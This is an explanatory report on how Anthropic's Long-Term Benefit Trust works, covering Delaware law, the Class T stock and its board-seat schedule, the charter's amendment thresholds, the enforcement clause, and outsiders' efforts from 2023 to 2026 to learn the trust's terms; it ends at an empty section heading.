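# What the public knows about how Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

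## What the trust is and what could be known about it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees that elects a majority of the board of directors of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, while the company was privately owned. For most of the next three years, outsiders had to work out how the trust operated from what the company, its lawyers and the trustees chose to publish, and from the few documents that Delaware keeps on every corporation formed there.

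### The board, the public benefit and the special stock

A board of directors is the small group with legal authority over a corporation. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts a company's business and affairs under the board's direction, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In practice, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* says directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors also need the stockholders' consent for some major transactions.

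Stockholders ordinarily elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that directors lean towards stockholders' financial interests because only stockholders have these rights. Anthropic considered this a particular problem for AI, which might greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company that built it.

Part of Anthropic's answer was its legal form, the public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, this is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

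Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. The public benefit gives members of the public no claim on the directors. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less). Anthropic said it wanted something more than this legal form because the form allowed directors to consider the public without making them answerable to anyone on the public's behalf.

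The company therefore changed who elects the directors. A Delaware charter may give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only the holders of that class then vote on removing those directors without cause. Anthropic created such a class, called Class T, and issued it to the trust. In 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described the stock's financial claim as very small. In October 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* reported, citing the company's registration statement, that Class T carried no economic rights.

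The trustees elect directors but, as trustees, have no vote in board meetings. The directors they elect sit with the other directors and owe the same duties to the corporation and its stockholders. If the trustees wanted a different chief executive, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would have to win a board vote. NDTV Profit likewise found nothing in the prospectus that gives the trustees direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, but notice alone does not let them block those actions.

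The trust is a purpose trust, an uncommon kind whose trustees hold property (here, the Class T stock) to advance a stated aim. This trust's aim mirrors the company's own. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, the people for whom trustees ordinarily look after property and who have a motive to watch the trustees and the legal standing to complain about them.

Delaware's purpose-trust statute, whose current text Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for an "enforcer" who can act if the trustees break the rules. The trust's terms can appoint one; otherwise the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, does. Someone with only a general public interest in the trust's purpose cannot, by default, ask the court to appoint an enforcer. An earlier wording of the statute, in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), also let a trust's terms name the person who may enforce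 it.

Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough. They did not specify the percentage or the length of time. On their account, then, the company has a right to police the trustees who help choose its board.

### Rules, people, acts and deliberations

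"How does the trust work?" is really several questions, and it helps to keep the kinds of information that would answer them apart.

The trust's rules are in several documents. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, sets the powers of the Class T stock, including how many directors it elects. The trust agreement is a contract that governs the trust's internal operation, including the trustees' purpose, their terms of office, how they choose their successors, whom they must consult, and who may enforce the agreement. Someone with only the charter could learn that the trust may elect a director, but not how the trustees choose a candidate, since that is a matter for the trust agreement.

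The trustees and the company also have a separate agreement about information and resources. As Morley and colleagues described it, the trustees can request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. How much the trustees can find out depends a good deal on how the two sides interpret those terms.

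The people involved are the trustees and the directors they elect. The trust also has an administrative trustee, which is not one of the five trustees and matters little here. It is a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers meant to keep the trust subject to Delaware's laws and courts.

Acts are what the trustees do with their powers: appointing a new trustee, electing or removing a director, consenting to a change in the trust's powers, or objecting to something the company plans. Some acts are much easier to see than others. A new director will eventually become known because the board's membership has changed, while an objection made by telephone may leave no record.

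Deliberations are what surrounds the trustees' acts, such as meeting minutes, the advice trustees give the company, the briefings they receive and the requests for information that the company refuses.

An outsider can know a lot about one of these and little about another. For example, a lawyer could study every clause of the trust agreement without learning whether the trustees have ever refused the company anything. A journalist could profile all the trustees and still not know what company information they are entitled to see.

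### What a private Delaware company has to publish

Delaware requires a private company to disclose very little beyond its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a company with more than one class of stock must set out the powers and rights of each class in its charter. The Secretary of State permanently keeps a copy of every filed charter document as a public record, and later amendments count as part of the charter. Since a class of stock gets its right to elect directors from the charter, Anthropic could not have given the trust this power without putting it on the public record.

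The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a free online search that shows details such as a company's name, file number, date of formation and registered agent (its official contact in the state). For $20, a searcher can also get the current filing history, but they must request the text of the charter separately.

Reading Anthropic's charter may not be enough to tell how much power the trust has. Delaware allows a charter provision to depend on facts outside the document, provided the charter explains clearly how those facts affect the provision. Anthropic tied the growth of the trust's power to dates and fundraising milestones. Anyone can check a date, but because Anthropic is a private company, outsiders mostly have to rely on its announcements to know whether it has reached a fundraising milestone. Delaware also lets a charter give some directors more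 votes than others, so a reader has to check that each director has one vote before counting seats to see who has a majority.

The bylaws, which contain a company's more detailed procedures, stay with the company. The Division of Corporations does not take them.

The Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* requires a corporation to file a report by 1 March each year with the names and addresses of all its directors on the filing date. Anyone may inspect the report. An officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in it commits perjury, so the list is good evidence of who was on the board that day. But the report need not identify which class of stock elected each director, and someone who joined and left the board between two reports need not appear in either.

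Trustees are harder to trace than directors. They hold the Class T stock, which makes them stockholders, and a corporation need not name its stockholders in its Delaware annual report, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Important Consumer Alert About Tax and Annual Report Scams*. The public has depended on announcements to learn who the trustees are. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California.

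A public benefit corporation must also give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the company's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts on how it has done, and an assessment of its success. The company has to make this statement public only if its charter or bylaws require it. Even a published statement could leave out the trustees, because the required contents concern the company's record on its mission.

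Deliberations are even more private. A company officer must record directors' and stockholders' meetings in a book that the company keeps. Stockholders can seek board minutes under a provision that Delaware amended in March 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025), but the general public has no such right. The recording requirement does not cover meetings of the trustees among themselves, because those are neither board meetings nor stockholders' meetings.

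A more basic reason the trust agreement stays private is that the purpose-trust statute doesn't require anyone to file it with the state. Anthropic's trust is a common law trust, which private parties create by agreement. It also has no beneficiaries who might ask for a copy of the agreement and pass it on.

The gap is hard to fill by reading the general law of trusts. Under the provision printed in the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020), a trust's own terms may "expand, restrict, eliminate, or otherwise vary" the general rules for trustees. An outsider can therefore read the default rules in the statute, but only the agreement would show which of them still apply to Anthropic's trustees. Trust agreements normally stay private, so the absence of a public copy is weak evidence about what is in one.

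A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more, through a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft confidentially, so the public learned of the draft some months before it could read a registration statement.

### One election, seen from outside

Suppose the trustees elect a new director. An outsider who has obtained the charter knows that the Class T stock carries the right to elect directors. The outsider can confirm the new director's name in the next annual report and, if the company announces the election, may also learn that the trust filled the seat.

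Outsiders still do not know who proposed the candidate, whom the trustees rejected, or what the company had told the trustees about its plans before they chose. The trustees may have run a long search and picked somebody the chief executive did not want, or the company may have sent them a single name that they approved within a week. The public record could look the same in either case. If the trustees objected to a plan and the company dropped it, there could be even less on the record, because outsiders might never have heard of the plan.

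That leaves the questions of what Anthropic, its lawyers and the trustees have disclosed about the trust's rules, people, actions and deliberations, and what an outsider can reasonably infer about the rest.

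## The first public account, 2023

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published a post on its website that explained the trust and named its trustees. In October, Morley and colleagues published a shorter essay on a corporate governance forum run by Harvard Law School. They were Anthropic's outside counsel, as they disclosed in the first paragraph, so they knew the documents as well as anyone but were also describing their own work for a client. Both pieces summarise the trust's rules without including the text of the trust agreement or the charter.

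Two news reports add some detail. Vox, an American news site, got an early look at the plans and wrote about them in July 2023, two months before the announcement. Time magazine covered the trust at the end of May 2024. Both relied on Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel (its most senior lawyer), to explain how the trust worked. Time disclosed that its co-chair and owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which had made a small investment in Anthropic.

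In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the documents for its 2021 Series A funding round already included an earlier version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", so investors had heard of the idea well before the public did. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to improve the legal structure and look for suitable people.

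### Seats on the board

Anthropic said in the announcement that it had amended its charter to create the Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round. The trust's power to elect directors would grow in stages tied to dates or fundraising, and in any event the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also created a board seat for Series C and later investors so that they would keep a direct voice.

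The announcement left out the dates, the amounts and the number of seats at each stage. Morley and colleagues gave the number of seats: the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

Vox had already reported which seats these would be. In July 2023 the board had four members:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive
- Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, who represented holders of common stock
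- Luke Muehlhauser of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, who represented the Series A investors
- Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led the Series C round

The trust would elect a fifth director that autumn and later take over the right to fill Daniela Amodei's and Muehlhauser's seats.

When the trust takes over a seat in this way, it gains the power to elect and remove the director, but the current director can stay. The trust could gain control of Daniela Amodei's seat without visibly changing the board. This makes the four-year promise ambiguous. Anthropic may have meant that the trustees would have chosen a majority of the directors by then, or only that they would have the right to. An outsider can judge the first by watching who joins the board, but to judge the second, they need the charter and a way to know whether the company has reached its fundraising milestones.

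Time reported that the trust could elect one director in May 2024, and that this would rise to two in July and three in November, because Anthropic had already passed the relevant fundraising milestones. It cited Israel and a copy of Anthropic's incorporation documents, but did not print the milestone amounts. On that schedule, the trust would have the right to elect a majority almost three years before the deadline in the announcement.

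The trust's first election came later than the autumn 2023 date Vox had led its readers to expect. Anthropic announced at the end of May 2024 that the trust had elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. Anthropic's earlier announcement had set no date for the first election, so it's hard to call the delay a broken promise. The trustees may have taken a long time to find someone they liked, or the plan may have changed after Vox saw it. None of these accounts explains the delay.

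### Choosing the trustees

The five initial trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports projects in the effective altruism movement

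Anthropic wrote that its board had chosen the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Israel told Vox that some board observers had also taken part, and called the group a cross-section of Anthropic's stakeholders. Time reported that the company's executives had picked the trustees. These accounts are compatible, since two of the four directors were executives, but they leave it unclear who had a vote. This matters because trustees choose their own successors, so whoever picked the first five had some influence over every later trustee.

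In the announcement, Anthropic wrote only that the trustees would elect future trustees. Morley and colleagues added that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Israel had told Vox that executives could not veto the trustees' choices.

A right to be consulted can still give the company influence. The trustees depend on the company for information, and they may not want a new trustee's term to begin with a dispute. The company can also enforce the trust agreement, so it could presumably sue the trustees if they didn't consult it at all.

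Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers explained that short terms make trustees face regular reassessment by their peers, which implies that a trustee can serve again. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic mentioned a limit on the number of terms, a way to remove a trustee mid-term, or a deadline for filling an empty seat.

In the announcement, the company said little about money except that the trustees had no financial interest in Anthropic. Vox reported that trustees would receive "modest" pay and no shares, and that the trust could not sell its Class T stock or collect dividends on it. Vox did not report the amount of the pay, which would help an outsider judge how independent the trustees are.

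### What the trustees must do, and what they hear about

Anthropic said the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly weighs the same three interests its directors must weigh, including stockholders' returns. Morley and colleagues likewise wrote that the trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. On these descriptions, the trustees' job is not simply to put safety first, and a trustee who gave no weight to stockholders' returns would be breaking the rules.

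A trust's terms normally set how careful trustees must be and whether they are liable for their mistakes. Neither account covers either point.

Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves mainly with long-range issues and extreme events. For example, it expected them to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The trustees would do this indirectly, since directors who know that the trustees can remove them have a reason to care about what the trustees care about. Anthropic also expected the board to benefit from the trustees' expertise. It did not mention in the announcement that the trust would have a role in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

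The trustees can't use their power in time unless they know what the company is planning. Anthropic called the trust's right to be notified of major actions "protective provisions", though the only protection it described was the notice. Morley and colleagues added that the notice comes in advance, which is a large part of its value.

The 2023 account did not list the actions that require advance notice to the trustees or specify how much notice they require. If Anthropic planned to sell itself to a larger company, for example, a month's notice would give the trustees time to question the directors, take legal advice and perhaps replace a director before the board voted, while a day's notice would leave time for little of this.

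Israel's comments to Time also raise doubt about what the directors would do even if the trustees were well informed. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back five days later under pressure from investors and staff. Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, partly because directors elected by the trust owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders, while OpenAI's directors had no such duties to stockholders. Time concluded that trust-elected directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had, and that the trust's influence was therefore limited.

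This conclusion overstates the law. All of Anthropic's directors owe the same duties, but those duties include weighing the public benefit, and the law gives directors wide latitude in how they weigh it. A board that dismissed its chief executive over a serious safety failure, after properly considering the cost to stockholders, would have a good defence.

Israel was also answering investors and customers who wanted to hear that the company was stable, so he had good reason to emphasize the trust's limits. Anthropic had focused on the trust's power in its announcement, which was written for the general public.

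Israel told Time that the legal form gave directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for anyone to sue them on the public's behalf. "Not a mandate" is a little too strong, since Delaware's statute requires directors to balance the three interests, though only stockholders can enforce this requirement.

### Changing the trust without the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was not yet ready to recommend this structure to other companies. The company wanted an arrangement that nobody could easily undo under pressure, but thought it had probably not got everything right on the first try. It therefore allowed changes, and expected that the trustees would agree to most of them.

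Morley and colleagues set out three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This works only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, with or without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on the second route was new. Anthropic had mentioned agreement between the trustees and the board without saying that the option would expire. The lawyers did not give a reason for the limit. An obvious one is that once the trustees elect most of the directors, requiring the board's agreement would provide little independent check on the trustees.

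They also wrote that the same three routes apply to the trust agreement, the charter, and the main contracts between the trust and the company. A large enough majority of stockholders could therefore presumably rewrite the trustees' purpose or cut back their right to information, as well as change the number of directors the trust elects.

The two accounts give different reasons for letting stockholders act alone. Anthropic presented this as a "failsafe" that the trust needed because it was experimental. Morley and colleagues described it as a failsafe "against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects stockholders' interests. The first reason suggests that stockholders might step in when the trust has stopped working, for example because two trustees no longer take part and the others can't agree, while the second suggests they might step in when the trustees are working as intended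 but are about to cost them a lot of money. Neither account mentions any restriction on the stockholders' reasons, so they could apparently use the same vote in either case.

How easily shareholders could use this power depends on how large the supermajority has to be. Anthropic wrote that the requirement would rise as the trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave percentages. A few large investors might quickly reach a threshold of 55%, whereas a single founder with a sizable stake could block a vote that required 95%. Stein-Perlman pointed this out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), an essay that called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Time had a copy of the incorporation documents and confirmed that the power existed, but did not print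 the percentages either.

Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion, and an obvious worry was that they might push through a change. Israel told Time this was impossible because neither company owned voting shares, so neither would count towards a supermajority. The same was true of the investors in an earlier round, Series B.

This answer means that Amazon and Google can't vote to change the trust as long as their shares stay non-voting, but also that the remaining stockholders need less of the company to reach the threshold. If, for example, a quarter of all shares carried no vote and the requirement were two-thirds of the rest, holders of half the company's shares could change the trust. Israel did not say who held the voting shares or in what proportions, so Time's readers still couldn't tell how many people would have to agree.

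### Who could take the trustees to court

Anthropic did not discuss enforcement in its announcement. The public learned only from the lawyers' essay that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues presented this as a way to hold the trustees accountable.

If the trustees overreached, for example by trying to use their seats on the board to shut down a profitable product for no good reason, stockholders would have the motive and possibly the means to sue. It's much less clear who would sue if the trustees neglected their job and let the company take reckless risks. The executives would be unlikely to sue the trustees for being too easy on them. Stockholders might, if they thought the risks threatened their investment or if they had invested because of the mission, but only those who had held enough stock for long enough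 would qualify. Nobody on the lawyers' list of who can sue represents the people affected by Anthropic's conduct.

The company itself can sue the trustees, but it would do so through its board. Once the trustees elect most of the directors, the decision to sue would fall to people the trustees can dismiss.

As with the supermajorities, the missing numbers matter a lot. A group with 1% of the equity for six months is much easier to assemble than one with 20% for three years. The lawyers also wrote of a share of the company's equity, which may differ from a share of its votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify to enforce the trust agreement even though they could not vote to change it. The essay does not settle this, nor does it say whether a successful group could ask a court to order the trustees to act, to remove them, or to make them pay.

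### The announcement page since 2023

Anthropic described itself in the announcement as a company of empiricists who wanted to see how the trust would work. It did not say how it would judge success, when it would review the arrangement, or whether it would tell the public about any changes.

In November 2026 the page still had its 2023 wording, with no note of any correction or update. The passages that Time quoted in May 2024 match it word for word, as does the sentence on supermajorities that Stein-Perlman quoted. Small edits elsewhere on the page are possible, but there is no evidence that Anthropic quietly rewrote the most important clauses.

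The page is out of date. It still describes the trust's board majority as a future event, although Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay remarked that this was odd, since the company continued to link to the page. The page also introduces the five initial trustees without mentioning that any of them has left.

Anthropic gave that news on another page, which a comment under the same essay quotes. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust had lost two of its five members within about seven months of the announcement. Time's article, published at the end of May 2024, reported Christiano's resignation but not Matheny's, and still referred to the trust's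 "five members".

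## The charter obtained and the trust agreement requested, 2024 to mid-2026

Zach Stein-Perlman made an early attempt to get more detail out of Anthropic. He ran AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed AI companies' safety practices. On 27 May 2024 he published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, with copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI safety. He listed three public sources on the trust, all from 2023: Anthropic's announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*; the essay by Morley and colleagues; and Vox's article.

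### What Stein-Perlman asked for

Stein-Perlman did not know how many stockholders it would take to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and he did not understand the clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust agreement. He also could not tell whether the trust had elected the director Vox had led readers to expect in autumn 2023, or who sat on the board and the trust. Because he could not read the trust agreement, he could not rule out other problems in it.

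He mainly asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and any other important documents. He cared most about the rules for changing the trust. He also wanted Anthropic to commit to announcing any change to the trust, and to explain its current state, including whether and when it had elected directors. If Anthropic would not publish the agreement, he thought it might be enough for an auditor to read it and publish their impression.

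The commitment to announce changes may be worth about as much as the trust agreement itself. Changes to the charter go on the public record, but nobody has to file a trust agreement with Delaware. Without the commitment, the parties could amend the agreement a month after publishing it, and the public would go on relying on the old copy.

Stein-Perlman wrote that he objected only to the secrecy around the trust. He was not asking Anthropic to make it stronger, and wrote that perhaps another group should have power over it in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. He wanted the exact text of the agreement because it is a legal document that determines what people can do to one another.

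### The replies

Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that the trust had elected Jay Kreps to the board. A day later, TIME published *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, which gave the dates on which the trust would gain its second and third seats. Some readers suspected that the essay had prompted the announcement, the article, or both, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence.

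He wrote in a comment that he no longer cared about seeing the fundraising milestones, since the article had given the dates. He was still worried about investors' power over the trust, and he now wanted to know who held voting shares if Amazon and Google did not. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that the two companies each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, so even with votes they could not have formed a large supermajority by themselves.

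Anthropic's staff said very little in public. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a reader asked Stein-Perlman whether he had contacted the company. He replied that he had already made some people there aware of his concerns. He added that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had responded to the essay by telling him that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. Stein-Perlman's account of this expectation included no date or list of documents.

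Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was more discouraging in the same thread. He said he had asked people at Anthropic many times to clarify various commitments, and all of them had told him that they couldn't and that he should go by the company's official publications. He described this as a general policy against staff giving answers that might look official. If he was right, employees would answer an outsider's question about the supermajority by pointing to the announcement, which did not contain the number.

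Other commenters disputed the essay's title. One of them, Cullen, argued that a body whose powers have legal and political limits still has powers. He would call the trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example with a simple majority, and he put the chance of that below 5%. Habryka thought the chance that the trust was powerless was probably above 10%. They could have settled much of this disagreement by reading one clause of the charter, but neither had it at hand. Cullen agreed that more information about the trust would be very valuable.

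Another commenter, Zachary Brown, expected that Anthropic's major investors already knew how the trust worked. If so, the company was keeping the terms from the general public, on whose behalf it had set up the trust, but not from those investors. Brown also suggested that the company might have an innocent reason for its silence, since strong terms could alarm future investors.

### What the charter contains

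On 11 June 2024, two weeks after the essay, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware. He described his findings the next day in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). The number he had asked Anthropic in May to publish had been in a public record all along.

The charter confirmed the schedule the magazine had reported, which gave the trust three of the five seats from November 2024. One of the other two seats belonged to certain holders of preferred stock, the kind of share investors buy in funding rounds, and the other to holders of voting common stock. Stein-Perlman did not know who these holders were.

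A commenter under the post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted the milestone that the announcement had left out. The last stage of the schedule began on whichever came first:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total

Counting back eight months from November 2024 dates the board's determination to about March 2024, roughly two months before the public learned of the schedule.

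The commenter also added up the amounts Anthropic had reportedly raised, got a total well above $6 billion, and concluded that the trust probably had its third seat by then. A reply confirmed that it did. But the total can't show when the directors made their determination, and it might not match the charter's definition of funds raised.

The most useful part of the charter was its rule for changing the trust's powers. Stockholders could approve a change either through separate votes of three groups, all of which had to agree, or through one combined vote of all the voting shares. Both kinds of approval became harder to get in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat.

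| Vote needed to change the trust's powers in the charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: voting common stock held by the founders | a majority | at least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | a majority | at least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| Or one combined vote of all voting shares | at least 75% | at least 85% |

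The combined vote leaves out non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to the trust's own Class T stock.

The 75% and 85% figures are two stages of a requirement in the same version of the charter, which set the date of the increase in advance. This matches Anthropic's statement in 2023 that the requirement would rise as the trust's power grew, although the required combined vote rose by only ten percentage points.

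Under this rule, investors who wanted to weaken the trust without the founders' agreement would have needed the combined vote. If the founders held 20% of the voting shares, everyone else together could have outvoted them with 80% before November 2025, but not after. If the founders held more than 25%, they could have blocked the combined vote from the start. The rule largely supports Cullen's view that a simple majority of stockholders could not override the trust, though before November 2025 the founders and a bare majority of each investor group could together have approved a change without any supermajority.

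On Stein-Perlman's reading, changing the trust's powers in the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholders' votes. (He gave the article number as IX in one place and XI in another.) On a full board of five, that means four directors. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of the directors it elected would have to support any change. Stein-Perlman expected this to protect the trust a great deal against charter amendments.

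This rule does not fit easily with the 2023 descriptions of the stockholders' power to act alone, in which neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned a board vote. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* said that Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter. Stein-Perlman suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

If he was right, the two documents have different rules for amendment. Stockholders who could not get a change to the charter past the board might still be able to change the trust agreement. For example, they could rewrite the procedure for choosing trustees without changing the Class T stock, and different people would then control the same votes. The charter does not show whether stockholders could do this.

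Another clause puzzled Stein-Perlman. As he read it, the Class T stock lasts until the trust decides to convert it, and Anthropic cannot take away its holder's powers while it exists. Taken literally, this would mean that no vote of any size could disempower the trust, and the thresholds would have no purpose. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and assumed he had misunderstood the clause. In a later comment he was still confused about it. He said he had no background in corporate law and wanted someone with that expertise to read the charter.

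The charter also showed that, from July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total voting power. That is not long to take legal advice and replace a director, especially if the five days include a weekend. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

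### Earlier and later versions of the charter

Stein-Perlman put the versions he had obtained in a public online folder. The software developer Simon Willison found it in February 2026 using Anthropic's model, Claude, while looking for Anthropic's equivalent of the mission statements that OpenAI files with the US tax authorities. Willison (2026) compared the public benefit stated in each version. The purpose of developing AI responsibly changed from "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to "the long term benefit of humanity" in every later version up to 2024.

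Neither he nor Stein-Perlman compared the voting thresholds across versions. The comparison would only make sense from 2023 onwards, when Anthropic created the Class T stock. Anyone with the folder could do it in an afternoon, and it would show whether the company had already adjusted the thresholds between announcing the trust and June 2024.

The folder also stops in 2024, which is a more serious limit. A charter lists the shares of each class, and Anthropic's classes follow its funding rounds, so Anthropic will keep amending its charter if it keeps raising money. Somebody reading the 2024 text in early 2026 could not assume that the thresholds were still in force and would have to order the current version from Delaware.

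### What the charter left to other documents

In his post on the charter, Stein-Perlman revisited his original worries. The charter did not explain the delay in electing Kreps or how the trustees had picked him. He found no major problem in the text, which he called a small positive update. He now knew the thresholds, which he thought were fairly low until November 2025. After that, he wrote, everything depended on who held which kind of stock.

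He then tried to work out who held which shares, but gave up because some Series C shares carried votes and others didn't, and he couldn't tell which investors had which. Another forum user thought that matching the share counts in the charter to press reports of each round would reveal much of this, but press reports rarely cover voting rights. Even so, Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable". In May, he had struggled to imagine why Anthropic would withhold the percentages unless they were embarrassing.

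Even the thresholds depend partly on a document outside the charter. In one of the separate votes, three-quarters of the founders' voting stock must approve a change. The charter defines "Founders" by reference to the voting agreement, a contract about how certain stockholders vote, so someone who has read only the charter can't be certain who counts as a founder.

A commenter under the post noticed that the voting agreement might also cover the trust's Class T stock, and wondered whether it let anyone direct how the trust voted. The commenter also thought the rules for calling a stockholder vote were probably in the bylaws, and listed the trust documents, the bylaws and the voting agreement as worth having. Delaware does not keep any of these on public file.

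### The enforcement clause

Stein-Perlman was still suspicious of the enforcement clause after he first read the charter. In June 2024 he wrote that most of the power Anthropic and its stockholders had over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, particularly their right to "enforce" it. He thought that right sounded like a straightforward way to subvert the trust.

He later reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He called this good news but said he had not verified it and was still somewhat suspicious. In January 2025 Campbell Hutcheson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that such clauses exist because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so somebody else must be able to. Hutcheson guessed that the clause let the company stop the trustees from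 departing from the trust's goals. He did not know whether it also let the company dissolve the trust.

Delaware's purpose-trust statute supports this explanation because it provides for an enforcer. The clause is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic meant to control the trustees. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested that the holding period also had an ordinary purpose, since it might deter an investor from buying a large stake, forcing a change of direction and selling at a profit.

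Even if the enforcement clause is of an ordinary kind, its terms could be unusual, and if enforcement matters only when the trustees break the rules, much depends on what those rules require. The commenter who had asked about the voting agreement also noted the lawyers' statement that trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission, and asked whether this obliged the trustees to make sure that Anthropic turned a profit. If so, a stockholder could sue whenever the trustees favoured an expensive delay. If the agreement only required the trustees to consider profit in good faith, the stockholder would have a much weaker case. The lawyers' summary is compatible with both readings, so this part of Stein-Perlman's question remained open even after he had accepted that the clause was probably normal.

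### The requests that remained

Stein-Perlman then reduced his requests to two. He wanted Anthropic to commit to promptly announcing certain large changes to the trust, and to publish the trust agreement and any other relevant documents. If it wouldn't publish them, he wanted it to at least let someone outside the company whom he trusted read them, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and report any big concerns. He wrote that this was no longer a high priority for him, but that he was annoyed that Anthropic boasted about the trust without having shown that it deserved the praise.

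The offer of a confidential reader answers the most obvious objection to publication, that the agreement might contain something commercially sensitive. The public would have had to trust the reader's judgment, and outsiders still would not have had the text even if the reader reported no big concerns. But accepting the offer would have placed very little burden on Anthropic.

Anthropic became more open about who was involved when it began listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website. Stein-Perlman welcomed this because a company is more likely to update such a page than an old announcement. But by summer 2026 Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement. In a later exchange on LessWrong, someone who trusted the company's current leadership described the amendments open to stockholders as extremely difficult and referred readers to the charter for details. That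 was a reasonable answer about the charter's own terms, but it didn't help readers who wanted to know about the trust agreement.

### Ratings and critics in 2025 and 2026

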